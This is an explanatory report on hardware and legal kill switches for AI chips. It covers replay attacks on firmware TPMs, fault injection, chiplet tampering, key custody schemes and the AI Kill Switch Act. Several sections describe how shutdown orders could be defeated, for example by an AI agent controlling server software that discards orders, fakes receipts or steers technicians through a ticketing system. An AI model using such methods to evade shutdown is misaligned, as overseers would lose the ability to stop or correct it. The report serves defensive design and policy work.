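A firmware TPM keeps its counters and other lasting data on a flash chip on the motherboard. It encrypts this data, so an attacker who removes the chip cannot read or edit it. The attacker can still copy the encrypted data and put the old copy back later. To detect this, newer flash chips contain a replay-protected monotonic counter, which the processor increases each time it saves new data. A mismatch between the counter and the data shows that the data is old.

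Werling and colleagues tested nine laptops and desktops, and found three ways to defeat this protection.

- Flash chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, leaked the key that authenticates their counter when the voltage dropped briefly. The leak took about a second. With the key, the researchers could report any counter value.
- AMD's processors did not check that the counter had gone up. A board between the processor and the flash chip could block the increase and report success.
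- Two AMD desktops had flash chips with no such counter and accepted an old copy without any further attack.

The equipment was cheap, and its main component was a $5 microcontroller, but the attacker had to remove the flash chip from the motherboard and put a board in its place. That takes longer and needs more skill than inserting something under a memory module.

The attacks were demonstrated on PIN codes. A TPM normally limits wrong guesses by counting them, and restoring the old data resets the count. At the measured rate, trying every four-digit Windows PIN would take 40 hours instead of 69 days. For a six-digit PIN on an encrypted disk, the time would fall from 19 years to 20 days.

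For a kill switch, the greater danger is a used licence that becomes valid again. Suppose a server records the last licence it used in its firmware TPM, and licence 57 permits eight days of work. The operator copies the contents of the flash chip before using the licence, then restores the copy on the ninth day. The server now has no record of licence 57 and accepts it again. The researchers' board restored the old data automatically at every restart, so a similar board left in the server might let the operator reuse one licence for years. The researchers did not test this, or any GPU, but the attack would work on any record kept in the same storage. If the TPM saves its clock and reset count there, the attack could also hide a night of unauthorised running.

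Licences tied to a fresh nonce, as in Petrie's security blocks, avoid the problem. If a design needs a permanent count, it is safer to store it on the same chip as the circuit that uses it. Three Intel machines without the special flash chips detected the old data, probably because the processor kept its own counter.

Werling and colleagues also found that the counters in all three brands of flash chip return to zero after 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number. Reaching it took about four weeks on Winbond's chips and six on the others. If a kill switch used such a counter for licences, the reset would make every old licence valid again. Macronix, one of the manufacturers, replied that reaching the limit would take about 680 years at the intended rate of use, but an attacker would not keep to that rate. A 64-bit counter would solve this, since it would take more than 300 million years to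 run out at Winbond's speed.

As of November 2026, none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Winbond was considering a new version of its chip. AMD had passed the report on for internal review. The researchers believe a firmware update could make AMD's processors check the counter, but the update would also need rollback protection, as Shen and Qin's software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors showed. Microsoft rated the PIN attack as moderate and agreed to recommend six digits instead of four, which slows down guessing but doesn't protect a licence record.

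### A stop that never reaches the processor

If the component that stops server 12 contains no secret, an attacker has to interfere with the check or with its effect. The crudest attack is to cut the timer's reset wire. Wiring the circuit like an emergency stop, so that a cut wire stops the machine, adds little protection because the attacker can connect a battery to the wire. Putting the timer and the processor on the same piece of silicon is better, because the attacker then has to alter wires far thinner than a hair.

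An attacker who induces a fault at the right moment can make the check pass when it should fail. Voltage faults are inexpensive to induce, as the attacks on flash chips show. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses need more equipment but can target particular signals inside a chip, according to the survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026). If passing one check lets the system run for a week, a single successful fault is enough for that week.

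Repeating the licence check only slows an attacker who can keep trying. If each fault succeeds one time in ten and the circuit runs three independent checks on every licence, the attacker succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, which takes about 17 minutes at one attempt a second. Shutting the chip down permanently after ten rejected licences reduces the attacker's chance to about 1 percent, but a run of damaged licences could then permanently disable a healthy chip. Sensors that detect abnormal voltages reduce that risk because they let the chip distinguish an attack from a damaged licence.

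An attacker with a focused ion beam can edit the chip's circuits. The machine removes or deposits tiny amounts of material, so it can cut the checking circuit's output or alter a built-in public key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that such equipment is getting cheaper, although features on modern chips are getting smaller and harder to find. The attacker has to edit each chip separately, which could be worthwhile for a few chips that run a stolen AI model, but hardly for the thousands that a large training run needs.

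### Changes made during manufacture

An attacker who alters the chip's design or the factory's patterns can compromise every chip made from them without visiting a data centre. The altered circuit could accept a second public key, or ignore an expired licence after receiving a particular sequence of data. It would pass ordinary tests because it works correctly until somebody uses that key or sends that sequence. The complexity of a modern AI chip makes ion-beam editing harder, but it also makes such a change harder to find.

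Many AI processors now combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package, and different companies may design and make them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes how a malicious chiplet could read, forge, alter or divert messages on the connections it shares with the others. If the licence check is on one chiplet and the computing cores are on another, a malicious third chiplet could discard the signal to stop. This is the same attack that a compromised network driver carries out on server 12, but it happens inside a single package.

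Designs for multi-chiplet packages often put the root of trust in a single chiplet. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* warns that an untrusted factory can compromise that chiplet, and that the chiplet cannot monitor everything the others do. It recommends security monitors that are physically separate from the connections the chiplets share. For a kill switch, this means running a dedicated wire from the checking circuit to each group of cores, or putting the check on the same chiplet as the cores. Neither option protects the kill switch if the factory that makes the cores is the attacker.

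### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Engineers distinguish between hardware that resists tampering, hardware that shows evidence of it, and hardware that responds to it. A seal that breaks when someone opens the case reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. A tamper-responsive enclosure might surround the chip with a mesh of fine wires and automatically erase the keys inside if any wire breaks. Some commercial HSMs already do this.

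Erasing keys protects receipts well. If opening server 12 destroys its attestation key, the thief can't get the key, and the authority notices that the receipts have stopped. But erasing the key does not stop the server, and a component that holds only a public key has no secret to erase. The response to tampering therefore has to disable the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists several ways to do this, including deleting a key the GPU needs to start, blowing internal fuses, and destroying the silicon with a thin layer of reactive metal. Deleting the startup key takes effect only at the next start, so a computation already in progress would continue unless the enclosure also cut the power.

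AI chips are difficult to enclose. They draw hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through the same barrier that keeps attackers out. The barrier also keeps technicians from repairing the chips. And false alarms do more harm than a watchdog's false resets, because each one could destroy a healthy chip.

An enclosure that needs electricity to detect an intrusion is also vulnerable while the chip is in transit or storage, unless it has a battery that lasts the whole time. Another approach derives the key from small manufacturing variations in the enclosure, which the chip measures at each start to recreate the key. If someone has drilled through the enclosure, the measurements differ and the key is lost. Researchers developed most of these methods for devices that are smaller and run cooler, and have yet to test them thoroughly on high-performance AI chips.

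### Many different circuits

Petrie's thousands of separate circuits make attacks with ion beams and lasers much less practical. The circuits don't protect against a change made during manufacture, which can alter all of them at once, and they offer little protection if they all depend on one wire that an attacker can cut.

Protective measures can also check one another. For example, a voltage sensor could trigger the same response as the enclosure's mesh, so that an attacker cannot study each defence separately. Because chip models differ, an attack that works on one may fail on the next, which limits the damage. Operators replace AI chips every few years, which gives manufacturers regular chances to fix a weakness. But an attacker who has unlocked an old chip can keep using it after everyone else has replaced theirs.

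### Guarded sites and known operators

Until better hardware arrives, the locks and guards that keep strangers away from servers are the main protection against memory interposers. Large cloud providers have this security in their data centres, but a remote user needs to know that a server is in one of them. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, pointed out that ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not who operates it. They suggested that cloud providers publish the permanent identifiers of their processors.

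Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, turned this idea into a working system.

1. When an organisation installs a server, it reads the processor's permanent identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It signs a certificate for that identifier with its own key.
3. Someone who wants to check the server verifies its attestation in the usual way and extracts the identifier.
4. They compare the identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate and reject the attestation if the two differ.

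A thief who extracts a key from a server at home cannot pass the check with it, because the manufacturer's certificate links the key to that server's identifier and no trusted organisation has signed for that server. Comparing the identifier with those that trusted organisations have signed for added about 5 milliseconds to each check. An organisation can also cancel a certificate when it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer.

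An attacker who wants false kill-switch receipts for 1,000 servers would therefore need to extract 1,000 keys instead of one. The system covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors but not GPUs, so it would not by itself prevent the borrowed NVIDIA attestation.

TEE Anchor relies on the organisation's honesty and physical security. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, whether through poor management or a compromised supplier. If someone extracts a processor's key before delivery, the organisation will certify the machine without knowing that its key was stolen. Resetting the processor's attestation data at installation can help where the manufacturer allows it.

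An operator who wants to evade a shutdown could also certify its own servers and then attack them, so a regulator needs outside confirmation. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, sends members to check where a machine is and adds it to a shared list only after a majority vote. Sakurai is right that this is costly compared with TEE Anchor, but unlike TEE Anchor, it provides evidence that does not come from the operator.

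### When a software attacker gains physical reach

TEE.fail requires both control of the operating system and physical access to the server. An AI agent that controls server 12's software already has the first, but it cannot insert an interposer, so it needs only a person with a few minutes at the server. A thief who breaks into the building still has to take over the software.

That person may not know they are helping. Data centres routinely receive replacement parts and maintenance visits, and technicians follow instructions from a ticketing system. An attacker who controls that system can create a work order to replace a server's memory module, and can make the server report memory errors so that the order looks justified. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of Battering RAM's designers work, says that an attacker could reach a motherboard through maintenance staff and that the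 attack can leave no trace.

The authority can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve any work on a server, using an approval system that the servers cannot reach. It can also treat every opened case as a possible theft and register a new attestation key before accepting further receipts from the machine. Registering a new key works for a TPM, which can create one, but works less well when the manufacturer has built the key permanently into the processor.

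Software can sometimes cause physical faults without anyone opening the case. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* mentions reading the same memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change, and misusing the controls that adjust a processor's voltage and speed. A management controller can often change voltages too. The root of trust therefore needs a power supply and memory that the rest of the machine cannot disturb.

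A supplier can reach many servers at once. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* lists insertion during supply as an alternative to direct access, so an altered memory module could arrive in an ordinary delivery of spares. The supplier would usually not know which server would receive the module. An operator can preserve that uncertainty by buying spares from several companies and choosing parts from stock at random, and can also inspect a sample of each delivery before installing any of it.

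## Who holds the shutdown keys

Hardware can keep software from stealing a key, but people still decide when to use it. The harm from a stolen, lost or misused key depends on whether it signs shutdown orders or renewal tickets.

| What happens | Key for shutdown orders | Key for renewal tickets |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | The thief can stop healthy machines, unless they also require a countersignature | The thief can keep compromised machines running |
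| The authority loses every copy | Nobody can order a stop | Every machine stops when its permission runs out |
| A key holder misuses the key | Healthy machines stop, or a necessary order never comes | A dangerous machine keeps its permission, or a healthy one loses it |

For an authority that wants to stop a dangerous AI system, losing a key that signs shutdown orders is worse than having it stolen, but theft is worse for a key that signs renewal tickets. The worse failure is also harder to notice in each case. The authority may not discover that it has lost a shutdown key until an emergency, unless it runs regular drills. If a thief issues tickets for server 12, the server keeps running, and the authority notices only if it compares the tickets it has signed with the machines it can see operating. The other two failures lead to false shutdown orders or missing tickets, which stop healthy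 machines, so the owners complain within hours.

An authority that loses a renewal key has little time to recover it. If servers have 24-hour timers and renew them halfway through, the first healthy servers reset 12 hours after the last signature. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence key would permanently disable the chips, because the matching public key is built into their circuits. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, a million chips would be worth $30 billion, so an attacker could demand a very large ransom by threatening to destroy the key.

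### Three approvals out of five

Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key. In an m-of-n scheme, n people or organisations hold keys and any m of them can approve a message. For example, the company that runs server 12, its cloud provider, a regulator, an auditor and a university might hold one key each, and stopping the server would require three signatures.

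An attacker who wants to forge an order has to corrupt m holders. To block one, enough holders must be absent or refuse that fewer than m remain, which takes

n − m + 1

of them. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both numbers are three. Raising the threshold makes forgery harder but blocking easier.

The table below assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance of having their key stolen in a given year and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and that these events are independent.

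| Signatures needed | Holders to corrupt | Holders absent to block | Chance of forgery in a year | Chance of a blocked order in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Keeping the keys independent matters more than the exact percentages. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year that one flaw exposes all five keys, the chance of forgery in the 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. The holders therefore need different devices, offices and employers. They also need separate ways to read the order, since Bybit's three signers all relied on the same false page.

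The scheme's security also depends on which device counts the signatures. If an HSM counts three approvals and then adds its own signature, anyone who steals the HSM's key doesn't need any of the five holders' keys. It is safer for the receiver to store all five public keys and check for itself that three different holders signed. A very small receiver could instead check a threshold signature, which is one ordinary signature that three holders produce jointly without ever putting the whole private key in one place.

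### Easier to stop than to restart

Wrongly stopping server 12 may lose its owner a day's work, while wrongly restarting it could give an attacker control again. The authority could therefore let any two of the five holders stop the server but require four to restart it. With the percentages above, absent holders would block a stop in only 0.05 percent of emergencies, and the chance that thieves could forge a restart would be 0.003 percent a year. A restart would have an 8 percent chance of having to wait for a fourth holder, which is reasonable given this protection.

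The two thresholds have to fit together. If s holders can stop the server and r can restart it, those who stopped it can keep it off only if

s + r > n.

Stopping the server takes signatures from two of the five holders, and restarting it takes four. Because these thresholds add up to more than five, the three holders who disagree with a stop cannot restart the server on their own. If a restart took only three signatures, they could undo the stop immediately.

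But two corrupt holders could then stop a healthy server and demand money to restart it. One remedy is to lower the restart threshold from four holders to three after 24 hours, so that the three honest holders could restart the server without the other two. A genuine emergency stop would still last at least a day if no more than three holders were corrupt. The receiver would need a clock that software cannot change.

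If every renewal ticket needs four of five signatures, any two holders can stop server 12 by refusing to sign. But four holders must be available for every renewal. If each is unreachable 10 percent of the time, a daily renewal would fail at the first attempt about once every 12 days.

Tickets therefore need automatic signers. If each signing machine is available 99.9 percent of the time, two or more of the five will be unavailable at once in about one renewal in 100,000, or once in 270 years with daily tickets. But an automatic signer can sign for an intruder, as happened at DigiNotar, so each holder needs an independent list of machines to refuse. If all five signers copied their lists from one server, an intruder there could restore server 12's permission by deleting one entry.

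### Backing up a key without copying it

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the key in different places. Each full copy makes loss less likely but gives thieves another place to look. Secret sharing reduces this problem by splitting the key into shares that are useless until someone combines enough of them.

A small example shows how three of five shares can rebuild a secret number, here 6. The owner picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and uses them in the formula

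f(x) = 6 + 3x + 2x²,

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The five shares are f(1) = 11, f(2) = 3, f(3) = 16, f(4) = 16 and f(5) = 3. Anyone with the first three can calculate

3 × 11 − 3 × 3 + 16 = 40,

which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17. Someone with only two shares learns nothing, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16 there is exactly one formula of this kind that fits both. Real schemes work the same way with much larger numbers.

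Suppose each storage site has a 1 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of destruction in a year, and the sites are independent.

| Backup method | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the authority loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Three full copies | 3% | 0.01% |
| Five shares, any three rebuild the key | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| Five shares, any two rebuild the key | 0.1% | 0.003% |

Requiring two shares is better by both measures than keeping three full copies. Requiring three shares protects better against theft, so it suits a renewal key, while requiring two may suit a key for shutdown orders.

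The computer that combines the shares gets the complete key, so it should be a new HSM rather than somebody's workstation. The authority has to rehearse the procedure before an emergency. When a share holder leaves, the authority can issue new shares of the same key, but three old shares would still rebuild it, so at least three of the old holders have to destroy theirs.

### Separate keys for batches of chips

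Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits how much a thief gains from one key. Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so a million chips would need at least 100 keys to keep each batch to about 10,000.

If a single key controls a million chips and has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, there is a 1 percent chance of losing control of all the chips that year. Dividing the chips equally among 100 independent keys, each with the same risk, raises the chance of losing at least one key to 63 percent, but each theft exposes only 10,000 chips. The average number exposed stays the same, so the benefit is a much smaller worst case. That benefit disappears if all 100 keys are in the same HSM. Smugglers could also buy chips from an exposed batch.

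### Replacing a stolen key

To replace a stolen key, the authority has to make the machines reject the old public key and accept a new one. It can sign the replacement message with a separate key that it keeps offline for this purpose.

This works fairly well for shutdown orders. The machines under threat are healthy, so their software passes the replacement message to the receiver. Compromised machines may discard the message, but they still accept orders signed with the old key, and the authority still has a copy of that key.

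A stolen renewal key is harder to revoke, because the thief can use it to keep compromised machines running, and those machines can discard any message that would make them reject it. The old key therefore has to expire without a message. A chip could contain five public keys, use only one at a time to check tickets, and permanently switch to the next after each year of operation. A thief who stole the first key in the third month could use it for at most nine more months of operation on any chip. The authority would keep the later keys offline and apart from the current one, so that one break-in could not expose them all.

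Petrie hardwires the public keys so that nobody can accidentally or deliberately misconfigure them later. A built-in schedule preserves that protection, but the authority can't change the schedule if a theft turns out to be worse than expected. An updatable key is easier to replace, but anyone who controls the update process can take over the switch.

### The case against remote disabling

NVIDIA, the world's leading maker of AI chips, opposes all such switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it calls them single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It points out that its GPUs are also in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars. It accepts software features such as remotely wiping a phone, because the owner chooses and controls them, but regards a hardwired switch as a flaw that the owner can never remove.

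NVIDIA compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications, but the government could read them using copies of the chips' keys that it kept in escrow. The comparison is only partly fair, because a stolen escrow key could expose private messages, while a stolen licence key reveals no customer data. But Clipper is a useful warning because of its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994. Users could evade government access because only a 16-bit checksum, with 65,536 possible values, protected it. If a licence check had a similar flaw, determined owners could evade it too, and it would still inconvenience honest owners.

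The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects mainly on political and commercial grounds. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, Castro argues that foreign customers would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. He notes that US officials have the same fear about Chinese-made port cranes and connected cars. He also expects the switches to raise costs and send buyers to foreign competitors.

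Proponents answer with shared control, designs that outsiders can inspect, and limits on what the keys can do.

Shared control protects well against the theft of one key, but not against a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures or a network failure that prevents healthy chips from renewing their licences. Petrie's mix of different security blocks reduces the first risk and licences that last for days reduce the second, but neither removes the risk completely.

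Shared control can also prevent one government from disabling another country's chips. Suppose each licence needs three of five signatures, and the United States holds two keys while India, Japan and France hold one each. Blocking a licence would take three refusals, so the United States could not stop Indian chips without another country's agreement, even to shut down a dangerous system. Castro was criticising proposals meant to strengthen US export controls, which rely on the United States being able to act alone, so shared control answers his objection only if the United States gives up that power.

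Publishing the design would address the fear of a secret backdoor if buyers could check that their chips match it. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to obstruct legitimate work, copy data or alter calculations. Auditors could inspect the design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips. If a factory had altered one chip in 100, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time, but the auditors would still have to recognise the change.

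Limiting what a kill switch can do reduces the damage if someone abuses it. A switch could apply only to data-centre AI chips, not medical scanners. Its keys could also differ in scope. A junior operator might be able to stop one server, while stopping a fleet would need approval from several senior staff. Some software products already offer shutdowns of different scopes. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one AI agent or a whole company account.

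These replies don't answer NVIDIA's objection about the owner's consent. A company that installs a switch for its own servers has consented to it, but a regulator's switch has to work even when the owner objects. The replies also don't fully answer Castro's commercial argument. Even if the circuits add little to a chip's cost, a customer who can buy a similar chip without a switch may prefer it.

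A government can also abuse a shutdown power without special hardware. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's account of one such order. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality at that scale, so the models became unavailable worldwide. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Hardware keys would extend that power to chips whose owners refuse to cooperate, which makes clear rules more important. Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) also warns that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. An m-of-n scheme can enforce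 an agreement about who may use the switch, but it can't determine when a shutdown is justified.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doubts that a shutdown mechanism should be the priority. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports his view that AI systems do not yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the claim that AI systems do not yet seize computers, though it did not involve a system that nobody could switch off. An authority that detects a dangerous system through monitoring would also still need a way to stop it.

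### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. The sponsor's text, dated July 13, applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

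Covered companies would have to maintain the technical capability to

- stop the system from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The definition includes sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction. If compromised software on server 12 discarded a genuine shutdown order for such a system, the company would have to report it. The definition also covers a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a shutdown mechanism, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

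The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have to do this "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline in hours. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

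A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. These provisions give some protection against abuse, although a healthy service might stay offline for days before anyone ruled on the order.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger penalty would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 percent of daily revenue. The bill also excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. As written, that might protect a company whose switch failed during an emergency.

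The bill doesn't prescribe any hardware mechanism. The word "hardware" appears only in its definition of an AI system. A company might therefore comply with the bill by using a shutdown command that depends on the operating system. The Secretary would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and these could recommend receivers outside the software stack, authenticated timers or signed receipts.

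### What signed receipts could add to the audit

Under the bill, confirmation comes from the company, which may be relying on compromised software. The Secretary could instead put a fresh nonce in each order and require signed receipts from the affected machines. However, even genuine receipts would not show that every copy of the model had stopped.

Receipts would be most useful for deciding where to inspect. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 servers, and valid receipts with plausible reset counts arrive from 9,940 of them. Inspectors could visit the other 60 first and then check a random sample of the rest. If the company had falsified 100 of the 9,940 receipts, a sample of 300 servers would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one with a falsified receipt. This method requires a complete register, because inspectors wouldn't expect a receipt from an unregistered server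 and so wouldn't notice that it was missing.

The duty to preserve data affects the design of the switch. Weights are normally on disk and survive a power cut, but recent logs may exist only in memory. If the receiver delays the power cut so that software can save the logs, compromised software might use the time to destroy evidence. It is safer to send logs continuously to storage that the server cannot erase.

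### Proposals in Congress and California

The AI Kill Switch Act was not yet law at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917 and that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, a sponsor will have to introduce it again in the new Congress that begins in January 2027.

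Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The sponsor's text of the bill predates the disclosure by eight days, which may explain the gap.

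Giella reports that in September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut down their systems.

On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts who would recommend changes to state law within two months. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) lists among the subjects for the experts a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. The order did not itself require a kill switch. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

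In their November report, the experts recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. Legislators cannot propose new bills to adopt these recommendations until they return on December 7. Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

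Regular shutdown drills could find faults that a single demonstration would miss, including a lost shutdown key. Each month, an independent organisation could choose a few servers at random, have the key holders sign a real shutdown order, and check the receipts against separate power meters. The drills would have to be unannounced, because a company that knew the date could prepare the chosen servers or call in key holders who are normally absent.
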